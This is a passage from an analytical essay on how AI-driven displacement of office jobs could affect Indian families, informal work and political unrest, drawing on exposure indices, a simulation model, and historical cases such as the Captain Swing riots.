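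American evidence is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by around 13 per cent relative to less exposed workers of the same age. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19 per cent. Indian firms do much of the same kind of work for American clients, so a similar effect in India is plausible, but wages and the organisation of work differ too much to assume it would be the same size.

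### Call centres and freelancers

Evidence from call centres is especially relevant to the Philippines, where they employ many people. In one large call centre, generative AI helped agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the less experienced agents gained most. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment and argues that a change of that size would disrupt India and the Philippines more than most countries.

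A 15 per cent gain means a call centre could handle the same number of problems with 13 per cent fewer agents. It could also keep all its agents if lower costs brought in 15 per cent more business. Because Manila's call centres mostly serve customers abroad, the number of jobs there depends partly on how many American and European companies decide to outsource calls they used to handle themselves. If software answered calls without any agent, extra business would create few jobs.

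Job losses from AI may show up earlier among freelancers than among employees, because a client can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. Betai and Chen (2025) studied a large online marketplace where clients mostly come from rich countries and workers from poorer ones. After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the total value of contracts by 48 per cent. A relatively small group of workers moved to more complex, better-paid tasks.

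Natarajan, Barua and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, and it was not statistically significant. They compared job postings before and after the new tools appeared, for tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does poorly. They also interviewed six freelancers, some of whom said simple projects were becoming scarce. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right, but the 39 per cent fall is too large to treat as a forecast for ordinary salaried jobs.

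Online freelancing is a natural fallback for a dismissed programmer, but Indian freelancers on these platforms mostly do software and technology work. The programmer would be seeking informal work in the same occupation that AI had just made less secure. Driving a taxi would provide better insurance, though it pays far less.

### How people live after a layoff

Most evidence about the families of laid-off IT workers comes from individual stories. Shiv, 52, whom Oracle laid off after 14 years, told Outlook India that he was applying to at least five companies a day without success and had begun to snap at his wife.

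Some of these workers have a financial cushion that few Ahmedabad mill hands had. The News Minute's *Will AI replace me?* describes one company's severance terms in India as two months' salary plus 15 days' pay for each year of service, with ₹20,000 for medical insurance and other dues. On those terms, an employee with 14 years' service would get about nine months' pay, and one in their first year would get about two. One worker dismissed after eight months also lost share options worth ₹1 million.

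Debt can use up that cushion quickly. Business Today (2026) describes a viral video about a man who had earned ₹4 million a year but was now driving a motorcycle taxi and struggling to pay ₹95,000 a month on his home loan. In what may be the same case, Storyboard18 reports that a laid-off engineer sent his family back to their village, rented a flat for himself, and earned what he could from taxi rides and freelance work. A commenter estimated that this kind of platform work rarely pays more than ₹20,000–25,000 a month, about a quarter of a ₹95,000 instalment.

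Relatives in the village probably housed the family or helped feed it. But a village household can't easily pay a city mortgage. A family can eat more cheaply and stop buying clothes, as many did in 2020, but it still owes the bank the same instalment every month. Relatives who help with a large loan may soon run short of money themselves.

Viral stories are a poor guide to what usually happens. A Finsafe survey of 4,532 professionals, which Business Today also reports, is somewhat better evidence of vulnerability. It found that 55 per cent were not financially prepared to cover their expenses if they lost their jobs, and that only 31 per cent had both an emergency fund and adequate insurance. The respondents were employed and judging what might happen, so the survey doesn't show how many dismissed workers turned to relatives, borrowed or took informal work. A survey that followed the same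 families before and after a layoff would be much more useful.

### How researchers calculate AI exposure

The hiring figures cover one industry, but most Indian office workers work elsewhere, in banks, schools, government offices and ordinary firms. Economists estimate how many of them AI could affect by measuring AI exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that current AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss.

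Murugan and colleagues calculate a country's exposure as the average score of its workers' occupations:

nᵢ = Σⱼ(cᵢⱼ × eⱼ) / Σⱼcᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of people in country i who work in occupation j, and eⱼ is that occupation's exposure score. Economists used this same kind of weighted average to measure exposure to tariff cuts.

Suppose a town has 10 clerks, 40 builders and 50 farmers, with invented exposure scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15. The town's exposure is the average across these workers, (10 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.15) / 100, or 0.215. This doesn't mean AI could take 21.5 per cent of the town's jobs, because the clerks might lose most of their work while AI might only help the builders with their invoices.

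The occupation scores come from the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute. Researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of the nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Experts reviewed the answers, and a model trained on the results scored the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues averaged these scores within 40 broad occupational groups and matched the averages to employment data for 141 countries.

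| Country | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Burundi (lowest) | 0.144 |
| Kenya | 0.199 |
| India | 0.217 |
| Philippines | 0.252 |
| Brazil | 0.278 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.281 |
| United States | 0.323 |
| Luxembourg (highest) | 0.37 |

The method assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, so a clerk in Pune gets the same score as a clerk in Warsaw. The occupational groups are also so broad that one combines lawyers with musicians. Averages can also mislead when a job consists of a chain of tasks, because if AI can't do one of them, the employer may still need the worker for the whole job.

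Murugan and colleagues checked their exposure scores against how much people in each country used AI, and the two matched closely. But countries with more office workers and higher incomes also use AI more, and after accounting for those two factors, the scores added almost no information about AI use. The check is therefore reasonable evidence that the scores identify places where people use AI, but not that they predict who will lose a job.

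### More income at stake than jobs

Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 14 per cent of India's workforce, compared with 61 per cent in the United States, but Murugan and colleagues estimate that they earn 30.4 per cent of India's total wages. The average worker in these occupations therefore earns about 2.7 times as much as the average worker in other jobs.

Weighting workers by pay would raise India's AI exposure score modestly, from 0.217 to roughly 0.26. This estimate relies on the relationship between office work and exposure across countries, which implies a score of about 0.18 for an average worker outside an office and 0.43 for one inside. The wage figures are an uncertain guide to family income, because wage statistics usually cover only employees and more than half of Indian workers are self-employed.

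Applied to India's 616 million workers, the 14 per cent comes to about 86 million people. The IT industry employs about 7 per cent of that number. The relatively mild effects on IT workers so far can't show what will happen to accounts clerks, whose employers may adopt AI later but also have less reason to retrain them.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses the same ILO exposure scores but separates jobs that AI might replace from jobs it might help people do. It does this using the average score of a job's tasks and how much the scores vary. A job is at risk of automation if AI could do nearly all of its tasks. If AI could do some tasks well and others badly, it is more likely to help the worker. Data from an American online platform support this distinction: demand for labour fell where average exposure was high but rose where exposure varied more between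 tasks.

An estimated 8 per cent of the world's jobs have a high risk of automation, and another 17 per cent are more likely to change with AI's help than to be automated. Clerical jobs have the highest risk. About 32 per cent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed in one of these ways, and about 15 per cent in low-income countries.

College graduates are almost as likely to work in exposed jobs in low-income countries (32.5 per cent) as in high-income ones (37.7 per cent). Poor countries have low overall exposure mainly because they have few graduates. A family there that sold land to educate a child may still depend on income from an exposed job.

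Poor internet access doesn't protect these graduates much either. In low-income countries, 13.2 per cent of college graduates have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 per cent of those workers are already online. But many people whom AI could make more productive, such as shop assistants, lack a connection. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may suffer the disruption before they get the benefits. They also warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which the kind of office jobs that once gave women and young people a route into better work never appear.

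The standard scores may well be too high for poorer countries, though, because surveys in 46 countries show that workers with the same job title do less analysis and use computers less in poorer countries. When Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for this, countries such as Ghana and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking. The correction probably fits a clerk in a small-town office who spends the day carrying files, but it seems to fit an IT worker in Bengaluru less well if she does the same tasks as a colleague in New Jersey.

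### What happened in the Tajikistan calculation

People can also be exposed through remittances. A farmer in Tajikistan may never use a computer but live on money from a son in Russia, whose economy has a higher exposure score. Murugan and colleagues therefore published a second score that accounts for where remittances come from. It was higher than the first in 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed 10 per cent of GDP.

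Tajikistan is the main example. It received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9 per cent of its GDP. In 2021, the latest year with data by country, about 79 per cent of its remittances came from Russia. Tajikistan's own score is 0.222 and Russia's is 0.298. The adjustment raises Tajikistan's score to 0.300.

That seems too high. Murugan and colleagues give no formula for the adjusted score, but a weighted average of Tajik and foreign exposure should fall between the two. Suppose the countries that send the money have an average score of 0.300, which is close to Russia's because Russia sends most of it. If remittances get a weight of 47.9 per cent, the result is:

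0.521 × 0.222 + 0.479 × 0.300 = 0.26

Even this may give remittances too much weight, because GDP doesn't include them. If Tajiks earn 100 at home and receive 47.9 from abroad, remittances are 32 per cent of the total, and the score falls to 0.25. The published 0.300 is almost exactly what results from averaging the sending countries alone, so it makes sense as the exposure of Tajikistan's remittances but not of its whole income.

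The calculation also assumes that migrants have the same mix of jobs as everyone else in the host country, which is doubtful. If Tajiks in Russia mostly do manual work, their average score might be closer to 0.18 than 0.30. The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

| How to count Tajikistan's income | Score |
|---|---|
| Jobs in Tajikistan only | 0.22 |
| Remittances as 32% of income, migrants in average jobs | 0.25 |
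| Remittances weighted at 47.9%, migrants in average jobs | 0.26 |
| Remittances weighted at 47.9%, migrants in manual jobs | 0.20 |
| Published adjusted score | 0.30 |

When migrants work in manual jobs, remittances lower the country's exposure instead of raising it. Murugan and colleagues could reply that a Russian builder's job depends on the rest of the Russian economy. If office workers in Moscow lost their salaries, they might buy fewer flats or compete for building work. The host country's average captures some of that risk, but measuring it directly would require tracking what happens to migrants' jobs when other people lose theirs.

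The Emirates' average of 0.281 is probably too high for the Indians there, who mostly do manual work, and the American average of 0.323 is probably too low for Indians in the United States, who are mostly professionals.

Remittances are only about 3.6 per cent of India's GDP, so including them at their proper weight would raise India's national score only slightly, from 0.217 to about 0.22. But for a couple in Kerala who live on the salary their daughter earns in Texas, exposure depends almost entirely on her job.

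### Do relatives have exposed jobs too?

No survey seems to record the occupations of all the relatives who would support an Indian worker after a layoff. If office jobs were spread randomly among workers, about one in seven of a clerk's working relatives would hold one. The true share is surely higher, because relatives tend to have similar schooling and, as the Mumbai survey of job referrals found, help one another find jobs.

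Exposure also rises with household income. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth, according to Gmyrek and colleagues. The gap is smaller in richer countries such as Chile. Gmyrek and colleagues give no figure for India, but its gap is probably wide too. A clerk's better-off relatives, who can best afford to help him, are therefore also the most likely to have exposed jobs.

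How much a family loses depends on whose income disappears. In a hypothetical family, two members have office jobs that pay ₹27,000 a month each, and two do other work for ₹10,000 each, roughly the national ratio between the two kinds of job. Together they earn ₹74,000. If one of the lower-paid workers loses his income, the family has 14 per cent less to live on. If one office worker does, it has 36 per cent less, and if both do, it has 73 per cent less. The family would then live on the remaining ₹20,000, which is less than one office salary.

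The loss is worse if the office worker was sending money to relatives elsewhere, because they would then need help too. Nobody appears to have counted how many households depend on an AI-exposed salary earned in another household. That number would be more useful than a national exposure score for judging whether informal support would be enough.

Differences between men's and women's work offer families some protection. In the Philippines, women's average exposure to AI is 0.296 and men's is 0.221, largely because women do more clerical, sales and professional work. A Filipino family with a daughter in a call centre and a son on a building site has two fairly different sources of income. In India the gap is smaller and reversed, at 0.200 for women and 0.224 for men, because more women work on farms and in household businesses. A clerk's wife may therefore keep her income when he loses his,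 but in many families hers is much smaller.

### Incomes that AI hardly touches

Most Indian workers don't have desk jobs. Skilled farm workers make up 35 per cent of employment in Murugan and colleagues' data, and Gmyrek and colleagues find that farming has very little exposure to AI in countries at any income level. AI can advise a farmer when to sow but can't yet transplant rice in a flooded field. Masons, cooks and porters are also fairly safe from direct replacement by software.

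This is the main reason to expect AI to strain family support less than the lockdown did. If the clerk's brother were a bricklayer, he could keep working and lend what he could spare. A government pension would also continue, and a government clerk might keep their job even after software could do much of the work.

But these incomes are mostly small, and some depend on incomes exposed to AI. During the lockdown, farm families suffered partly because relatives in cities stopped sending money. A cook or driver in Bengaluru may work for a programmer, and a builder may depend on programmers buying flats. Brazil's tariff cuts also hurt shop and transport workers, and something similar could happen around India's IT districts if many well-paid people lost their jobs.

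India's IT workforce may matter more to consumer spending than its size suggests. The investor Saurabh Mukherjea told the Carnegie Endowment that about 40 million Indian income taxpayers earn between ₹500,000 and ₹10 million a year. If every IT worker belonged to that group, they would make up about one in seven of India's middle-class taxpayers. The true share is lower because some IT workers earn less, but it is probably still far above 1 per cent.

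### If displacement speeds up

The evidence so far shows slower hiring, layoffs at particular companies and possibly a loss of routine mid-career jobs, but not a collapse in Indian office employment. There are forecasts of much faster change. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* cites one from the research firm Gartner, in which AI automates 80 per cent of customer service by 2029, and rightly presents it as a forecast, separate from measured results.

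In the first of two invented scenarios, employers remove a tenth of India's 86 million office jobs over two years. That would displace about 4.3 million people a year, or 0.7 per cent of the workforce. This is roughly seven times the national rate at which hand spinning disappeared in the late nineteenth century. If the lost jobs paid the average office wage, the country would lose about 3 per cent of its wages, which everyone still earning could replace by giving up about 3 per cent of their own.

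In the second scenario, half of all office jobs disappear within five years. About 43 million people lose their jobs, and their lost pay amounts to 15 per cent of all wages. To replace it in full, the remaining earners would have to give up about 18 per cent of their pay.

Both calculations assume that displaced workers earn nothing afterwards and that nobody else's wages change. They also spread the burden evenly over the whole country, which families can't do. In the first scenario, a national contribution of 3 per cent would be affordable, but the invented family with two office workers could still lose 73 per cent of its income while a nearby farming family lost nothing. Even moderate displacement could therefore overwhelm the families whose members lose their jobs.

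## A simulation of whether informal work absorbs people displaced by AI

In both scenarios of large office job losses, many displaced workers would probably find informal work. That would help their own families, but it might lower the earnings of people already doing the same work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates this with a model of a whole economy, using values chosen to resemble a typical Latin American country, where about half of all workers are informal.

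### How the model works

The imaginary country has two kinds of business. Formal firms make goods they can sell abroad, such as phones. They use workers, machinery and AI, and buy the AI from foreign suppliers. Informal firms sell things locally, such as haircuts, and use only labour. A single household supplies all the workers and owns all the firms, and it can move its members between the two sectors at any time.

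Formal output depends on machinery (K) and on Z, which combines AI (M) with formal labour (F). With productivity set to 1, the equations are:

formal output = K⁰·⁴ × Z⁰·⁶

Z = (0.1Mʰ + 0.9Fʰ)¹ᐟʰ, where h = (σ − 1)/σ

The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms use AI in place of workers. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about σ per cent more AI for each worker.

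Suppose a firm spends ₹10 on AI for every ₹90 it spends on wages, and the price of AI halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 1.5, the firm uses so much more AI that it spends about ₹14 on it for every ₹90 of wages, and workers get a smaller share of the total. If σ is 0.8, it spends only about ₹8.70, and workers get a larger share. Economists call AI and labour substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate both values. Nobody has measured σ for AI in Latin America, so they inferred a plausible range from studies of which occupations AI could affect.

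The informal sector is simpler. If N is the amount of informal labour:

informal output = N⁰·⁶⁵

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before. If the number of barbers rises by 10 per cent, their total output rises by only 6.4 per cent, so each barber produces about 3 per cent less.

The last equation links the two sectors. People move between them until an extra hour of work pays the same in both:

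W = p × 0.65 × N⁻⁰·³⁵

W is the formal wage and p is the price of informal goods relative to formal ones. The right-hand side is the value of what one more informal worker would produce. If formal wages fall, people move into informal work until that value falls to the same level. But if customers will pay more for informal services such as haircuts, the informal sector can take on more people without cutting their pay.

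### A 1 per cent fall in the price of AI

When AI is a substitute for workers, formal firms respond to its lower price by buying more AI and employing fewer people, who move into informal work. But the firms' costs have also fallen, so they produce and earn more. The household spends part of the extra income on informal goods, which raises the price of those goods and supports wages. The country also borrows less from abroad, interest rates fall, and firms invest in machinery that makes their remaining workers more productive.

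When AI complements workers, firms that add AI also want more workers. Investment rises about twice as much as in the first case, and wages rise much more.

The table treats the published totals for five years as proportions and converts them into average changes. The paper describes the changes in formal output but gives no comparable figure for them.

| Average change over five years | AI substitutes for workers (σ = 1.5) | AI complements workers (σ = 0.8) |
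|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.0005% | +0.0045% |
| Informal employment | about +0.003% | about +0.006% |
| Wage, measured in formal goods | +0.02% | +0.08% |
| Formal output | up | up by more |

These effects are very small. In the substitution case, a country with 10 million formal and 10 million informal workers would lose about 50 formal jobs and gain about 275 informal ones. One reason is that the simulated cut in the price of AI is small and temporary. A tenth of the remaining cut disappears each quarter, so after five years AI costs almost as much as before.

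Fewer than a fifth of the 275 extra informal workers come from formal jobs. The rest appear because the household chooses to work more when pay rises. Informal employment also grows about twice as much when AI is a complement and nobody is displaced. A growing informal sector is therefore poor evidence of displacement, both in the model and in India's headcounts.

The wage gain is also smaller than it looks, because the last equation implies that the price of informal goods rises slightly faster than the wage whenever informal employment grows. A worker can afford more formal goods, such as phones, but slightly fewer informal ones, such as haircuts.

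The results depend on consumer behavior as well as technology. With the standard settings, formal employment falls only if σ is above about 1.35. Between 1 and 1.35, AI replaces workers, but the formal sector grows enough to offset this. If people switch easily between formal and informal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88. If they tend to buy the two together, formal employment can fall even when AI complements workers, because the informal sector needs so many workers that it bids up wages.

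The paper's welfare estimates are harder to trust. In the complementary case, wages and informal employment both rise, so informal workers' total earnings must also rise, but the welfare table lists them as a loss of 0.38 per cent.

An appendix simulates a scenario closer to what many people fear, in which firms reorganise their work around AI even though it hasn't become cheaper. If AI is a substitute, formal employment falls and formal output drops for a time. The household then spends less on everything, so informal employment, informal output and wages fall too, and informal work doesn't absorb the displaced workers. The same happens if AI is a complement, but the declines are smaller.

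### More sellers and fewer customers

A small example shows why local spending matters. Suppose 100 informal workers in a town share ₹10,000 of spending a day, so each earns ₹100. Ten people who have lost office jobs start selling the same things. If customers spend no more than before, average earnings fall to about ₹91. If the loss of their salaries also cuts local spending by 10 per cent, average earnings fall to about ₹82.

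In the first case, the ten newcomers earn ₹909 between them, and the original 100 workers lose the same amount. Informal work has absorbed the newcomers, but their earnings have come out of existing workers' incomes, much as happened to the Waghari vegetable sellers in Ahmedabad. In the second case, the original workers lose ₹1,818, twice as much. To keep everyone at ₹100, local spending would have to rise by 10 per cent.

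Montes-Rojas and colleagues' equations also give about ₹91 if spending on formal goods doesn't change. Their more favorable results for cheaper AI come from growth in the household's income.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how the two earlier scenarios would affect India's unincorporated non-farm businesses, which employed 128.1 million people in 2025. The estimate assumes that every displaced office worker joins one of these businesses. In the last column, spending at these businesses falls by the same percentage as the country's wages, 3 per cent in the first scenario and 15 per cent in the second.

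| Office jobs lost | New informal workers | Average earnings if spending holds up | If spending falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| One in ten | 8.6 million | 94 | 91 |
| Half | 43 million | 75 | 64 |

The smaller loss looks manageable, since these businesses have recently added more people than that in one year. The larger one would cut average informal earnings by more than a third, including those of families that never had an office worker. There would probably be fewer newcomers than these figures imply, because some people would find other salaried jobs and some clerks already work in such businesses. But newcomers would cluster in trades that are easy to enter, so tea sellers could lose much more than the average.

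India already shows some signs of crowding in low-skill work. Ahmed and colleagues found that elementary occupations, such as labouring and cleaning, added about 23 million workers outside farming between 2018 and 2025, nearly all of them working for wages. Real wages in these jobs grew by only about 8 per cent over the seven years, while professionals' real wages grew by 22.6 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that more people may have been pushed into low-skill work while employers also wanted more low-skill workers. Demand must have grown, because wages still rose, and most of this happened before AI could have displaced many people.

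Many of the self-employed also earn little. About three-quarters of those outside farming worked alone, and they earned an average of ₹427 a day in real terms. The 7 per cent who employed others averaged ₹961.

### Where the model is too optimistic

The model's most important simplification is its single household, which pools everything its members earn. This amounts to full risk sharing across the whole country, so a displaced clerk can't go hungry while his cousin prospers. In effect, the model assumes that the family safety net works perfectly. Montes-Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say who gains and who loses. They propose a version with separate formal and informal households, in which the informal ones spend all they earn.

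Workers in the model also change sectors instantly and for the same pay. In India, the median salaried worker earned about ₹15,000 over 30 days in 2025, the median self-employed worker ₹12,000 and the median casual worker ₹9,000, according to Data For India's *What do India's graduates do?* A typical move out of salaried work could therefore mean a pay cut of 20 to 40 per cent, even before crowding lowers pay further.

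Brazil's experience supports the basic mechanism but not its speed. Informal work grew where tariff cuts had destroyed formal jobs. *Exports, Labor Markets, and the Environment* (Góes, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) finds that informal work shrank, relative to other places, where exports had created formal jobs. But informal work took most of two decades after the tariff cuts to absorb people who would otherwise have been jobless. The model has no joblessness. When employment falls in both sectors, the household has chosen to work less because pay is lower.

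The simulation may also overstate how much of the gain from AI stays in the country. It assumes that formal firms become more productive and can sell abroad at an unchanged price, so the country gets richer. That assumption might fit a country whose factories use AI to make car parts, but India's IT firms sell work that AI makes cheaper everywhere, so their foreign clients can demand lower prices. Some of the gain would then go to companies in New York or London, whose staff don't buy from informal sellers in India.

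The size of the shock matters too. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* estimates that a human call-centre agent costs ₹8–20 a minute and a professionally managed AI voice system ₹4–9. An employer who switched could save around half, which is a very different decision from responding to a 1 per cent price cut. Montes-Rojas and colleagues solve their model by approximation around its starting point, so a cut 50 times as large produces an effect 50 times as large. The model therefore can't show a company closing a whole department once the software becomes good enough.

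σ also varies across formal work. AI may be a close substitute for a customer-service agent who resets passwords and a complement to one who handles complicated complaints. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but by May 2025 it was recruiting people again because quality had suffered. In India, professionals gained both jobs and pay between 2018 and 2025, so substitution had not yet outweighed any complementary effect among them. This is weak evidence about clerks, or about the much more capable AI of 2026.

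The Latin American setting, by contrast, may make crowding look worse than it would be in India. Where half of workers are formal, losing a tenth of formal jobs could add 10 per cent to the informal workforce. In India, where nearly nine in ten workers are already informal, the same loss would add only 1 or 2 per cent. Losing customers is probably the greater danger in India, because office workers are few but earn about 30 per cent of all wages.

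### Do graduates take informal work?

Most Indian graduates with jobs already work informally. Only 40 per cent of employed graduates have formal jobs, according to Data For India, and half of those jobs are in government.

Graduates looking for work often take informal jobs as well, but not quickly. The *State of Working India 2026* report from Azim Premji University followed young men with degrees for a year after they reported being unemployed. About half still had no work at the end of the year, and only around 7 per cent of the group had found a permanent salaried job, according to IDR's *The changing nature of work in India*. So roughly six in seven of those who found work had taken something else. The India Forum's *The Failed Promise of Higher Education* describes this as informal, casual or otherwise precarious work, and The Star's *Why wait for a bus that won’t come?* (2026) mentions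 gig work, self-employment and farming.

Many are holding out for better jobs. *India Has A Future With Plenty Of Work, But Fewer Jobs* (Ranade, 2026) describes graduates who spend long periods preparing for government exams. *Graduate Unemployment Trap Leaves Millions Waiting Years For Stable Jobs* (Free Press Journal) reports that about 80 per cent of unemployed people in Tamil Nadu were doing so.

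While these graduates wait, their parents usually support them. Family support is partly an alternative to informal work, since a graduate whose father has a salary can afford to turn down a delivery job. Poorer families have less choice. IDR also reports that among men aged 15 to 24 who had left education, the share who said they left to support their household rose from 58 per cent in 2017 to 72 per cent in 2023. If the parents also lost their jobs to AI, many graduates would have to stop waiting at about the same time, just as informal work was becoming more crowded.

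Informal work sometimes pays better than formal work. *Gen Z and shifting workforce preferences* (Kumar, 2026) reports that some skilled workers on one service platform earn more than ₹40,000 a month, which is above the starting pay for several IT jobs. But these are among the platform's better earners, and few dismissed clerks have the skills to join them. *AI and the vanishing first job* (Pokharna, 2026) reports that more than 45 per cent of employed graduates are already overqualified for their jobs.

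The survey evidence covers young men early in their careers. A clerk in his forties with rent and school fees to pay can't spend a year waiting, so he would probably take informal work sooner. He may also find a labourer's job harder.

### AI inside the informal economy

The model assumes informal workers have no AI, which is reasonable for a barber but less so for a self-employed graphic designer. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* roughly estimates that a designer there might charge ₹150–3,000 for an image that AI can produce for a few rupees.

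AI can also change informal work without automating it. Delivery and taxi platforms use algorithms to allocate jobs and influence pay, and many workers believe that a person makes these decisions. Pension Policy International's *India's Informal Sector and AI* argues that these algorithms could reduce earnings, and that AI-run online shopping could take customers from street vendors and small shops. Both effects are plausible, but the commentary doesn't measure either.

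Robots now do some of the work in at least one dangerous manual job. Chennai's water board began using robots to clean sewers in April 2024, and they cleaned more than 5,000 manholes and storm drains in their first year. The city had a strong reason to buy them, since 498 workers in India died while cleaning sewers and septic tanks between January 2019 and June 2026. The robots usually cost more at the outset than paying workers. In most informal manual work, nobody is willing to pay extra to replace a cheap worker, so low wages still help protect workers from being replaced by robots.

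That protection may not last. Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), a Chinese translation of Financial Times reporting, describes Indian manufacturers filming people at work and American technology companies buying the videos to train robots. This shows that companies want such robots, but it doesn't show that they can make them cheaply enough yet.

Bringing informal firms into the formal economy could also speed up automation. A workshop that pays cash and keeps no accounts, for example, has little use for accounting software. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which compares exposure across countries, points out that enforcing labour law raises the cost of workers, while better finance and record-keeping make it easier for a firm to automate.

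AI has created some informal work too. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) examines people in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela who prepare data for AI systems through online platforms, often without the protections of formal employment. Because the buyers are abroad, this work can bring in money when local customers have little to spend.

AI tools could also make existing informal trades more productive. Lenders could use a shopkeeper's digital payments to judge whether she can repay a loan, and about 82 per cent of rural households own a smartphone and could use simple AI services on it. But workers may not keep much of the benefit if everyone in a trade adopts the same tool. In a simulation by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, a general rise in informal productivity increases output and employment but lowers the price of informal goods, so wages buy more informal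 goods but fewer formal ones. The paper's main text predicts higher wages instead, so the result is uncertain. However, the price of Indian handloom weavers' cloth similarly fell when the flying shuttle made them faster.

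## When job loss leads to political unrest

If informal work becomes crowded and relatives run short of money, some displaced workers may vote for a different party, join a protest, or turn to crime or armed rebellion. People can change their vote without risk, but a protest achieves little unless many people turn out, and a gang or rebel army needs weapons, money and leaders as well as recruits. Evidence that job loss changes votes is therefore weak evidence that it causes violence.

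### Why losing work might lead to unrest

The most obvious mechanism is grievance. People who lose their livelihoods feel wronged and want somebody to put it right. If grievance matters most, unrest should follow large losses that people consider unfair, particularly when they know whom to blame. Layoffs are easier to protest against than hiring freezes, because laid-off workers can blame their employer, while people who would have been hired without a freeze may never find out.

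Economists tend to stress opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by joining a gang or an armed group. Suppose a gang offers a man ₹15,000 a month, and he would want ₹8,000 of that to make up for the risk of prison or injury, so the offer is worth ₹7,000 to him. He refuses if day labour pays him ₹9,100, but accepts if he has no work or if newcomers to day labour push his earnings down to ₹6,000. Even badly paid informal work can therefore keep people out of crime, but less reliably as it becomes crowded.

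Job loss also reduces tax revenue, so a government has less to spend on police and relief just when it needs more of both. Armed groups may then find the government easier to challenge. But a poorer government is also less valuable to seize. *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict* (Bazzi, 2014) compares the opportunity-cost theory with these two theories about the state.

| Mechanism | Expected effect of widespread job loss |
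|---|---|
| Grievance | More protest and changed votes, especially where people know whom to blame |
| Lower opportunity cost | More crime and armed recruitment, mainly among people with no other work |
| Weaker state | More violence where police and public relief are already poor |
| Smaller prize | Less fighting over control of the government |

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

England's "Captain Swing" riots are the best-measured case of a machine causing unrest. In more than 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832, farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires, looted, broke machines and attacked the authorities. One of their main targets was the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husks. Hand threshing had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five.

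In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent, while summer unemployment was no different.

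That comparison could mislead, since farmers who feared a riot might have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were worth buying only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had seen no less unrest in earlier decades. The main remaining doubt is whether wheat parishes had some other reason to riot in 1830, such as that year's poor harvest.

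The soil method implies that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots. This estimate is far too high because the advertisements used to count machines missed most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement for one. If the advertisements captured one machine in nine, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per machine. The evidence that machines caused riots is strong, but the exact number of riots per machine isn't reliable.

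Labourers' fallback options seem to have mattered a great deal. Many labourers had kept a cow or some sheep on common land until landowners enclosed it. The link between machines and riots was stronger where enclosure had gone further. In parishes closer to a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work, the link was only a third as strong as in more distant ones. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

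The commons were an informal safety net, and farm labourers could leave for the factory towns. Moving to another city would help a displaced clerk less, so clerks would need other kinds of work to move into.

Threshing machines also took away work that most labourers in a village relied on during the same few months. Office workers displaced by software in India would live among neighbours with other jobs, except perhaps in the IT districts of cities such as Bengaluru. They would find it harder to organise than the labourers did, and they would have no local machinery to destroy.

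### Import competition and American votes

In rich democracies, job loss has more often changed elections than started riots. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied American politics after Chinese imports surged in the early 2000s. They measured each area's exposure much as researchers had for tariff cuts in India and Brazil. To separate Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they isolated the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export.

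Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by 13 percentage points more in a heavily exposed district than in a lightly exposed one, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. The 13-point estimate is only marginally significant, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive".

The change in seats was much larger than the change in votes. Republicans' share of the congressional vote hardly changed, but they did better in close races. In presidential elections, their share rose by nearly one percentage point more in heavily exposed counties than in less exposed ones between 2000 and 2008, and the shift persisted in 2016. A small shift in votes can therefore change who governs, even if most displaced workers vote as they always have.

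The same economic loss also pushed different groups in opposite directions. In counties where non-Hispanic white people were a minority, greater exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 percentage points, again at the expense of moderates. Autor and colleagues suggest that groups may compete harder for public money when there is less of it. People may also identify more strongly with their own ethnic group after an economic shock, and politicians may encourage this.

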